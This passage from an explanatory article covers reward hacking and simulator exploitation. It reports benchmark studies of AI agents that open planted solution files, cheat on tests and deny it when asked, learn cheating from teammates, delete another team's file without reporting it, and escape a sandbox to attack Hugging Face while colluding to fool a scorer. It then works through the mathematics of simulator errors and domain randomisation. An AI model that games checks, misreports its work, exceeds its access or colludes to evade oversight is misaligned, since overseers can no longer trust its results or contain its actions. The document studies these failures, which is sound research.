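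In both studies, the agent used the same mock database with people as with simulated customers, so comparing the two groups could not have revealed a mock tool that accepted impossible requests. The example of the full flight above is hypothetical.

### Planted answers in Terminal Bench

NIST, the US standards institute, describes how a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, can accidentally leave the answers within an agent's reach. Agents are tested on fixing old bugs in open-source software. Newer versions of the software already contain the fixes, so an agent that can get a newer version can copy the answer, though a programmer might well do the same at work and would be right to.

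In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), Roth, Bercovich and Efroni plant such answers on purpose. Researchers usually detect reward hacking by having people or language models read the record of a run, and both make mistakes. A planted answer makes detection automatic:

1. A script copies each task's reference solution and tests into a folder that the agent can reach.
2. It adds a note that explains what the folder contains.
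3. A monitor records every time the agent opens or changes one of the planted files.
4. After the run, the scoring program reads the monitor's record.

Roth and colleagues did this for all 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.1, a revised edition with fewer accidental loopholes. In August 2026 they published results for five models, each with five different instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed a planted file:

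| Model | No instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid a possible leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

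A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, and naming the forbidden files brought it close to zero. Gemini's rate rose with the general warning. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a designer who knew exactly where the loophole was could close it.

The paper describes all of these rates as a lower bound, since the monitor misses any exploit that was not planted. The rates may also overstate deliberate cheating. The monitor records that an agent opened a file, whatever it did next, so an agent that searches every file in its workspace would presumably trigger it. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, which would fit agents that find the folder while looking around. The note in the folder, as printed in the paper, also does not forbid anything. In one run without any instruction, Claude Opus 5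 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them, which many employers would accept.

The runs with a warning are better evidence. In one, Gemini considered whether the planted solution was an unintended exploit, decided that copying it was valid problem-solving, and copied it. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder, but it reasoned that running the files in it, which it had already done, might be allowed.

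A model's low cheating rate on one kind of loophole is a poor predictor of its rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran all the models except Gemini on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written task and an agent can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of those tasks, but on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie, another benchmark. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four models with the planted answers and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), an earlier paper by Roth and others that introduced the method in text games, also found no consistent pattern across kinds of loophole.

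### Cheating rates in late 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), published by a Chinese technology outlet.

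Newer models do much better on a test by the security company Gray Swan, which opened a public results site at the start of December. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The OpenAI and Gemini 4 figures below come from the tracker's front page, and the others from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

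| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

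The higher rates from the planted answers are consistent with this, because Roth and colleagues tested older models. Claude Opus 5, which was in both tests, cheated 14.1% of the time here and 17.4% of the time in Roth and colleagues' test under the general warning. Its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated less than a third as often on Gray Swan's test.

The small differences at the top of the table mean little. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

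Rates of reward hacking also depend heavily on how the task is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess as a test of its ability and could access a chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own thinking, Astra used the engine in none of five runs.

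Stricter wording can also increase cheating in some models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that when the security company Dreadnode told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, the average cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

An agent that behaves well alone may cheat in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to new problems, even with no teammates' work to copy. On these, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted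 cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

### Exploits that keep working

Unlike the sliding walker's trick, a coding agent's exploits can carry over to real use, because its training environment often runs the same operating system, programming language and test software as the company that later uses the agent. An incorrect program that passes a weak set of tests in training will also pass those tests at the company, which may not notice the error until a customer does. Making the training environment more realistic would not prevent this, because it is already accurate.

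In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The same command would delete the same file in a real company. Tricks that depend on a lenient simulated customer are closer to the robotics cases, because a real customer can complain.

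The test environment may not be sealed off from the real world, either. In one of the UK institute's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a solution and ran code that contacted an internet service outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert, according to 茄子. No damage resulted. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped an offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

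## Why optimisation seeks out the errors

Agents have found errors that engineers overlooked for years, such as the unlimited speed in HalfCheetah. Finding them takes no special ability, because any procedure that keeps the policy with the highest score tends to keep one whose score is too high.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an engineer has ten walking policies that would all earn the same return on a real robot. The simulator gets each return slightly wrong, and the errors are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. For a policy chosen at random, the simulator is right on average. But the engineer chooses the policy with the highest simulated return, and the highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 points. The figure rises with the number of candidates:

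| Policies compared | Average overrating of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Doubling the standard deviation doubles every figure in the table.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by estimates such as net present value. Someone who always takes the top-ranked option should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the chosen policy c and the truly best policy b. The estimate for c is at least as high as the estimate for b, and the true value of c is no higher than that of b, so

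estimate(c) − truth(c) ≥ estimate(b) − truth(b)

The right-hand side averages zero, because b is the best policy regardless of the errors. The left-hand side, the amount by which the simulator overrates the chosen policy, therefore can't be negative on average. The proof does not require the errors to be Gaussian or independent.

Overrating is greatest when the policies have equal true values. If one policy is much better than the rest, it will usually be selected because it is better. For two policies whose true returns differ by d points, the average overrating is 0.56 × exp(−d²/4), or 0.44 points when d is 1 and 0.06 when d is 3. Shared errors also reduce the effect. If a simulator adds the same amount to every return, the ranking stays correct. Many errors in robot simulators affect all the policies, but seldom equally. A simulated motor that is too strong helps most gaits a little, but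 greatly helps those that need strength.

The Gaussian example is too mild in one respect: Gaussian errors are rarely extreme, so the figures in the table grow slowly. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln n) as an upper limit on the average highest of n draws, and puts that average at only 6.45 for ten billion draws. A simulator bug can add far more than that to a policy's score. Suppose one policy in a thousand triggers a bug worth 100 points. A random sample of ten policies has about a 1% chance of including one that does. With 1,000 policies the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. The overrating therefore jumps when the search gets large enough.

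Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. Suppose the engineer measures returns relative to a typical policy and expects true returns to vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the simulator's error has a standard deviation of σ, Bayes' rule multiplies each estimate by 1/(1 + σ²). For an ordinary gait with σ = 1, a simulated return of 2 shrinks to 1. For a strange sliding gait with σ = 3, a simulated return of 5 shrinks to 0.5, so the engineer would prefer the ordinary gait. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these probability distributions. This is a serious difficulty with a simulator, because the engineer would need to know in advance which motions it models badly.

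### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, apply similar reasoning to robot simulators. They write ξ for the physical quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as masses, friction and delays, and treat ξ as random. J(θ, ξ) is the expected return of a policy with adjustable weights θ in a world with physics ξ. The designer wants a policy that does well on average over all these possible worlds:

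J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]

Training can use only a limited number of simulators. If it uses n of them, with physics ξ₁ to ξₙ drawn from the same distribution, it maximises the average

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) × Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)

The *simulation optimisation bias* is the expected amount by which the best average return found in simulation exceeds the best return truly attainable:

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

Both maxima run over all policies, and the expectation runs over the random draws of the simulators.

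Muratore and colleagues show that the bias is never negative by using Jensen's inequality, a general rule about averages. Applied to maxima, it states that the average of several maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average. To see why, let θ* be the policy with the highest true return. For any draw of simulators,

max Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ*)

because θ* is one of the policies over which the left-hand side takes its maximum. Averaging both sides over all draws leaves the expected simulated optimum on the left. On the right it leaves J(θ*), since each simulator comes from the same distribution as the possible real worlds. The bias is therefore zero or more. It is zero only if θ* does at least as well as every other policy in each set of simulators that training might draw.

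A small example shows the size of the effect. A robot will walk on a floor that is equally likely to be grippy or slippery, and it has three possible gaits:

| Gait | Return on grippy floor | Return on slippery floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long strides | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Tiny steps | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Moderate steps | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Moderate steps are truly best, with an average return of 6. With one simulator, training never finds them. If the simulated floor is grippy, long strides win with 10 points, and if it is slippery, tiny steps win with 8. The best simulated return averages 9, so the bias is 3. The same calculation for larger numbers of simulators gives:

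| Simulators drawn | Best simulated return | Bias | True return of the chosen gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 1.50 | 5.50 |
| 4 | 6.88 | 0.88 | 5.38 |
| 8 | 6.42 | 0.42 | 5.49 |
| 16 | 6.19 | 0.19 | 5.67 |

Adding another simulator to training can never raise the expected simulated optimum. With three simulators A, B and C, a policy's average return over all three equals the mean of its averages over the pairs AB, AC and BC. A search over all three has to use one policy for every pair, and choosing a separate policy for each pair would do at least as well. So the best average return over three simulators is at most the mean of the best average returns over the pairs. Each pair is a random draw of two simulators, so the expected optimum for three simulators is at most the expected optimum for two. The same argument works for going from n simulators to n + 1.

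The true return of the chosen gait, shown in the last column of the table, rises, dips and rises again, although the bias falls at every step. A fall in the simulated optimum is therefore evidence that the policy is less overrated, but it doesn't guarantee a better policy. The engineer's disappointment is also larger than the bias. With one simulator, the engineer expects 9 points and gets 5. Of the missing 4 points, 3 are the bias and 1 is the *optimality gap*, the amount by which the chosen policy falls short of the best one. Muratore and colleagues estimate this gap from simulations, and their training algorithm, SPOTA, stops once the estimate is small enough.

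In one example, a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus wants to fly as low as possible and can adjust only the spring. Even with 30 randomly drawn planets, the lowest average height found in simulation was about 0.9 metres below the lowest average truly attainable.

The result depends on the real world coming from the same distribution as the simulators. If every simulated robot has a battery that never runs low, drawing more simulated robots won't lower the simulated optimum to what a real robot can do. A simulator can also be harder than the real task. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, at the temperature where it did best, scored higher in the real game than in the imagined one. The bias is an average over many possible simulators, so it doesn't predict the direction of the error in any one of them.

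### From overrating to misranking

A simulator that overrates policies leads to a worse policy only if it also ranks them in the wrong order. A simulator that doubled every return would be extremely inaccurate, but the best policy in simulation would still be the best in reality.

Take the sliding walker from the first section, and suppose the slide earns 120 points in simulation and walking earns 100. On a real robot, walking might earn 90 points and the slide 5. This pair of policies is a *value inversion*. In symbols, two measures of value J₁ and J₂ have an inversion if, for some policies π and π′,

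J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π)

Both inequalities have to be strict. If the simulator gave the two policies equal scores, it would fail to separate them but would not reverse their order. The faulty PhysX engine produced several inversions among five robot policies.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward can avoid ranking a worse outcome above a better one. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic alone and nothing for cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth 2 points. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe. It ties some outcomes that the true reward separates, but across all eight combinations of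 rooms it never ranks a worse one above a better one.

The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another cleans the attic and kitchen 90% of the time and does nothing otherwise. The proxy gives the first policy 1 point and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.8. Because the proxy gives the same score for cleaning the attic alone as for cleaning both rooms, the 10% chance of doing nothing is enough to put the worse policy ahead.

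Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an *open subset*. A policy gives a probability for each action in each state. Roughly, a set contains an open subset if, for at least one of its policies, it also contains every policy reached by changing these probabilities slightly. On any such set, two reward functions have one of three relations:

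- One of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.
- They are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order.
- They have a value inversion.

If a set of policies contains an open subset, no proxy on that set can be a harmless simplification that ignores some distinctions. Excluding bad policies does not help, because the set of policies within some fixed margin of the best return also contains an open subset. Keeping only policies that nearly always take the same action in each state does not help either, for the same reason.

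### The same result for simulators

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the corresponding theorem for transition models. On any policy set that contains an open subset, two transition models that are neither trivial nor equivalent always have a value inversion. A simulator with even a slight error will therefore misrank some pair of policies, unless the error leaves the whole ranking unchanged.

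The earlier proof for rewards does not directly apply to transition models. In the formula from the first section, the return is a sum of R × F, so doubling the reward R doubles the return. The transition model affects the return through the visit counts F, and its effect builds up over many steps, so the return is not proportional to it. The new proof instead uses how each return changes when the policy changes.

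The *gradient* of a return is the direction of change in the policy that raises the return fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, p for taking a long step on flat ground and q for taking one on a slope. Near the current policy, raising each by 0.01 has these effects:

| Change | Simulated return | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| Raise p by 0.01 | +3 | +1 |
| Raise q by 0.01 | +1 | +3 |

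The gradients of the simulated and real returns point in different directions. Raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by 0.01 changes the simulated return by 3 − 1 = 2 points and the real return by 1 − 3 = −2 points. The policies before and after this change form a value inversion. Whenever the two gradients are not aligned, some direction produces an inversion. If they point in exactly opposite directions, following either one does so.

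The only remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way wherever neither is zero, in which case the two models are equivalent. The hard part of the proof is extending this result from a small region of policies to all of them. With finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, and two such functions that are aligned throughout a small region must stay aligned elsewhere.

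The condition about open subsets excludes any policy network with fewer adjustable weights than there are states, because it cannot set the probabilities in each state independently. Ha and Schmidhuber's very small controller is one example. Neither theorem guarantees an inversion for such a network, though one can still occur. The theorems apply most directly to a policy that stores separate probabilities for every state.

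### Whether training reaches an inversion

These theorems prove that a misranked pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the wrong policy will perform much worse in reality. In the example with p and q, training in the simulator would raise p and q together in the ratio 3 to 1. Raising p by 0.03 and q by 0.01 adds 10 points in simulation and 6 in reality. At this stage, training would therefore not make the harmful change that proves the theorem.

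It may do so later. A simulated return can always be split into two parts:

simulated return = real return + error

Training raises the sum, and early on much of the gain usually comes from the real return. Suppose that a robot can run at any speed x in metres per second, that its simulated return is 10 − (x − 3)² and that its real return is 10 − (x − 2)². The difference between them, the error, is 2x − 5, which grows with speed. Training moves the robot towards the simulated optimum of 3 m/s:

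| Speed | Simulated return | Real return | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| 1 m/s | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 2 m/s | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 3 m/s | 10 | 9 | +1 |

Both the simulated and the real return rise up to 2 m/s. The real return can't improve beyond that, so the last point of simulated return comes entirely from a larger error. Optimisation seeks out errors in the sense that it raises whichever part of the simulated return can still rise, and once the real part has reached its maximum, only the error can. Yin and colleagues saw the same pattern when prolonged fine-tuning in a video model raised simulated results and lowered real ones.

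If a large bug lies close to the starting policy, training may exploit it before learning anything useful, as probably happened with Sims's twitching swimmers. If reaching the bug requires a temporary drop in reward, as the HalfCheetah cartwheel did, training may never find it.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their own definition arguably too strict. It treats both directions of an inversion alike, although some inversions are much less worrying than others. For example, a policy that solves climate change might earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find it. A simple policy of this kind matters more, they note, because training may pass through it early. The designers would then see good results and trust the proxy, only to see the true reward fall as training continued.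 They suggest that later work should weight each inversion by how likely training is to encounter it.

### Where the two problems differ

In one direction the two problems are interchangeable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that any inversion caused by a wrong transition model can also arise from a wrong reward in the true world. For the walker, let F_slide and F_walk be the visit counts of the two policies under real physics, and define a new reward for each state and action as

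R′ = F_slide − F_walk

This reward is positive where the sliding policy spends more time than the walking policy and negative where it spends less. The sliding policy's return minus the walking policy's is the sum of (F_slide − F_walk)² over all states and actions, which is greater than zero. So sliding earns a higher return than walking under R′ in a perfectly accurate world, just as it did under the original reward in the faulty simulator.

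The construction is mathematically useful because it shows that simulator exploitation is a special case of reward hacking in this narrow sense. It reproduces the wrong ranking of only one chosen pair, and nobody would write such a reward for a robot. It also gives no way to repair a simulator by editing the reward.

The reverse is not true, because some reward errors can't be reproduced by changing the transition model. Suppose an agent faces two buttons, and one policy always presses the first while another always presses the second. Rewarding the second button instead of the first reverses the ranking of these policies. No error in the transition model could do this, because the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, not on what happens afterwards.

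For rewards, Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies is finite, such as the checkpoints saved during training, there is always a non-trivial proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but reverses no pair. Their method changes the true reward gradually until some pair of policies is about to swap places. At that point the pair is tied, and the resulting reward is unhackable because no pair has been reversed. Such a proxy may also separate policies that the true reward ties. A proxy that only adds ties, which they call a simplification, does not always exist. The 2026 paper adds a small condition that the original theorem needed, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. The theorem does not guarantee that the proxy a designer chooses is unhackable.

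No such guarantee holds for transition models. The paper's counterexample has two states, each with one correct action that earns a point. One policy is always correct, a second takes the same action everywhere and so is correct in only one state, and a third is never correct. The policies rank in that order under every transition model, so there is no counterpart to a proxy reward that differs from the true reward but is still safe.

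The paper describes exploitation as persisting "even in finite policy sets", but exploitation is impossible in this counterexample. It rules out only a general theorem like the one for rewards. The paper leaves open which finite cases allow a simulator that is wrong about some ties and still safe.

A simpler argument is often more useful for choosing between saved policies. If the simulator's estimate of each policy's return is off by at most B, and the true returns all differ from one another by more than 2B, the simulator ranks the policies correctly. For example, if the real speeds of a few candidate policies differ by at least 0.3 m/s and the simulated speeds are off by at most 0.1 m/s, the simulator puts the candidates in the right order, even if it misranks many policies that nobody trained.

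### The simulation lemma

An engineer using an argument like this needs to know how large B can be. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives a limit on the error in a policy's return when the transition model or reward is slightly wrong. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) replaces that limit with the smallest one that holds in every case.

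Assume the reward is correct and lies between 0 and 1 at each step. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two transition models assign to the same event at the next step. If a simulated robot slips 2% of the time where a real one slips 3% of the time, and no other difference is larger, δ is 0.01. Let γ be the discount factor and h = 1/(1 − γ) the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100.

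Run the same policy in both worlds from the same state. After one step, at least a share 1 − δ of the probability falls on the same states in both. After t steps the shared part is at least (1 − δ)^t, so the expected rewards at that step can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t. Adding up these differences, with later ones discounted, gives the limit

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

The older lemma has h(h − 1)δ instead. With h = 100 and δ = 0.05, this gives 495 points, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to a proof that counts new errors at every step, even after the two worlds have nothing left in common. Their formula gives an error of 83 points, which is still large but possible.

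They also limit the harm from training in an inaccurate simulator. The policy that scores best in simulation can perform at most 2B worse in reality than the best real policy, because the simulator might underrate the better policy by up to B and overrate the worse one by up to B.

### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* combines this limit with a weaker definition of exploitation that ignores small inversions. Two transition models are *ε-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies, one policy scores more than ε points higher under the first model and the other scores more than ε points higher under the second. The gap between the policies' scores then differs by more than 2ε from one model to the other. Each policy can contribute at most B to that difference, so the models cannot be ε-exploitable if B is ε or less.

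Solving B = ε for the horizon gives the *safe horizon*, the longest effective horizon for which this guarantee holds:

H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

With ε = 1, the most a policy can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of δ = 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.0001 allows 101. A simulator has to be a hundred times as accurate for the agent to look about ten times as far ahead. For a robot that receives 50 commands a second, 101 steps take about two seconds. The formula gives a theoretical reason for keeping simulated rollouts short.

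The figures look less severe if the tolerance grows with the length of the task. One point is 9% of the maximum return over 11 steps but only 1% over 101. If the designer instead accepts inversions of up to 10% of the maximum return, the safe horizon becomes 1 + 1/(9δ), which is about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,112 for δ = 0.0001.

The limit is exact in the worst case. In the paper's example, one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state, and the other sends it to a worthless state for good with probability δ. The wrong model swaps the two actions. Most errors do less damage. The paper also compares the formula with four pairs of small three-state models, using a discount factor of 0.9 and a simple family of policies:

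| Relation between the models | δ | Largest actual inversion | Largest the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| One model trivial | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| Exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

The pair with δ = 0.81 has a much smaller inversion than the one with δ = 0.64. A simulator's distance from reality is therefore a poor predictor of how exploitable it is, unless δ is very small. Whether the errors change the order of policies matters more.

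Applying the formula to a real robot is difficult, because δ depends on the true transition model and on the single worst state. One bad contact in an otherwise excellent simulator can push δ close to 1. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot's position and speed vary continuously. If a physics engine predicts that a foot will land at exactly one point and the real foot always lands a micrometre away, the two models never give the same next state. δ is then 1, and the formula gives a horizon of 1 + ε, or two steps when ε is 1, even though a micrometre makes no difference to most walking policies. A useful guarantee for robots would have to depend on how far apart the predicted states are, as the bound on compounding errors in learned simulators does, and not only on whether they coincide.

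## Randomising the simulator

A policy trained in a single simulator can rely on anything that stays the same from one episode to the next, including the simulator's mistakes. If the floor's friction changes every episode, a gait that needs one exact value will fail in most of them, and training will favour other gaits. Engineers therefore vary whatever they are unsure about, hoping the policy will handle the real world as one more variation. Training on more randomly drawn simulators also reduces the simulation optimisation bias.

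### Noise and minimal simulations

In 1995 Jakobi and colleagues tested an early form of this on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with infrared and light sensors. They measured the noise in its sensors and motors, then evolved controllers in simulations with no noise, the measured noise, or twice the measured noise. After five evolutionary runs per noise level on each of two tasks, they ran the controllers on the real robot and marked out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation:

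| Noise in the simulation | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective, and each is an average over only five controllers. Two of the failures are more informative than the marks. One controller from the noise-free simulation always turned by exactly ninety degrees, so in simulation it could circle the room forever despite being blind on one side. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it eventually hit things.

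The other failure came from too much noise in the simulator. A light-seeking controller drove forward only when the sensors on both sides gave a strong enough signal. When it faced the lamp, both signals were slightly too weak, but the doubled noise occasionally pushed them over the threshold. The controller had come to depend on this noise, so on the quieter real robot it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

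Jakobi (1997) explains in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that controllers could rely on the extra noise because it was present in every trial. The remedy is to vary the simulation between trials, including the amount of noise, and to score each controller by its average performance over several trials.

Jakobi also argues that a simulation treated this way can be very crude. The programmer models only the few interactions that the task needs, such as how the wheels respond to commands, and varies them slightly so that controllers learn to tolerate inaccuracy. The rest of the simulation is filler, which the programmer varies so much that no controller can succeed by relying on it.

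In the test, a Khepera robot passed a lamp on one side of a corridor in a T-shaped maze and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulation replaced the junction by moving the robot from the end of one straight corridor into the middle of another, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so the infrared readings from that stretch of wall did not correspond to anything in the real maze. The simulation made them high in some trials, low in some and random in others. It also varied the corridor's width, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section from trial to trial.

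The simulation took about 300 lines of code. In about four hours it ran the equivalent of 17 months of robot time, and an evolved controller then made the correct turn in all 60 real trials. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation. Jakobi doesn't report any maze controllers that were evolved without the variation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the success was due to it.

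Jakobi states two limits that still apply. First, controllers are certain to ignore the filler only if its variations have nothing in common, and filler can be hard to recognise. Second, if the simulation varies too much, no reliable controller evolves.

### Domain randomisation

The modern version for reinforcement learning is *domain randomisation*:

1. The engineer chooses which simulator parameters to vary, such as masses, friction and delays.
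2. The engineer gives each one a range or another probability distribution.
3. At the start of every episode, the program draws a value for each parameter.
4. The learning algorithm changes the policy to raise its average return over these episodes.

In the notation of the previous section, J(θ, ξ) is the return of a policy with weights θ in a simulator with physics ξ. If φ stands for the chosen ranges, training looks for

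θ*(φ) = the θ that maximises E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from the ranges φ

Training can favour a trick that fails in some copies of the simulator, because the objective is the average score across copies. Suppose the intended gait earns 100 points in every copy, while a trick earns 130 where it works and 40 where it fails. The trick has the higher average if it works in more than two thirds of the copies. A policy with memory could do better by briefly trying the trick and continuing only if it worked. Randomisation removes the incentive to exploit an error only if the error varies enough that exploiting it lowers the average score.

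### SPOTA

Plain domain randomisation gives no indication of when a policy has seen enough simulators. SPOTA, the algorithm of Muratore and colleagues, trains extra policies to find out:

1. Draw a set of simulators and train a *candidate* policy on them.
2. Draw a new set, start from the candidate, and train a *reference* policy on the new set. Repeat this several times with fresh sets.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in every simulator of that reference's set, with the same starting states and sensor noise. Record how much more the reference earns.
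4. If a reference earns less than the candidate, its training has fallen short. Replace it with a better reference for that simulator, or count the difference as zero if there is none.
5. Calculate a cautious upper limit on the average difference.
6. Stop if the limit is below a threshold β. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

The comparison deliberately favours the references, because each one trained on the simulators used in the comparison. If training always found the best policy, the expected difference would equal the candidate's true optimality gap plus the simulation optimisation bias, so a small difference would mean that both are small.

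For step 5, SPOTA uses the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. It draws many new samples from the recorded differences, with repeats allowed, and averages each one. The upper limit is twice the original average minus a low percentile of the new averages. If the original average is 40 points and the fifth percentile is 34, the limit is 2 × 40 − 34 = 46 points. In simulators drawn from the same ranges, the candidate should then have a roughly 95% probability of falling short of the best policy by at most 46 points.

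This assurance requires a lot of extra simulation. With ten references, each trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only one eleventh of the simulated experience is used to train the policy that will control the robot. The estimate can also be too low if the references are poor, because the candidate then looks good by comparison.

Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two real machines: the Ball-Balancer, which tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the Cart-Pole, which moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They compared it with PPO, trained in a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values, and with EPOpt, which also randomises the simulator but concentrates on the episodes with the lowest returns. All the methods solved the tasks in simulation. On the real machines, the PPO policy succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials with the ball and none of 10 with the pole, while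 the policies trained with randomisation succeeded in most cases.

This is good evidence for randomisation but little evidence for SPOTA's stopping rule, because EPOpt has no such rule and also transferred. The final upper limits were 46 points for the ball and 55 for the pole. The ball task gives at most 1 point per step, and a real trial lasted 2,000 steps.

The limit applies to a real robot only if the robot's physics could have come from the chosen ranges. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this. All the policies lost more on the real Cart-Pole than on the Ball-Balancer, which the researchers blame on effects missing from their simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear.

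### Choosing the ranges

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, optimise the randomisation ranges. An outer search proposes ranges, an inner one trains a policy on them, and the policy's return in the target world guides the next proposal. They trained a simulated hopper and walker in the physics engine DART and used a second engine, MuJoCo, as the "real" world. Optimised ranges raised the return in MuJoCo by an average of 102% for the hopper and 80% for the walker. The starting ranges were crude, with a variance of 1 for every parameter, including masses, damping coefficients and gravity. The gains therefore show that bad ranges lower the return, but not that a search would find better ranges than an experienced engineer would.

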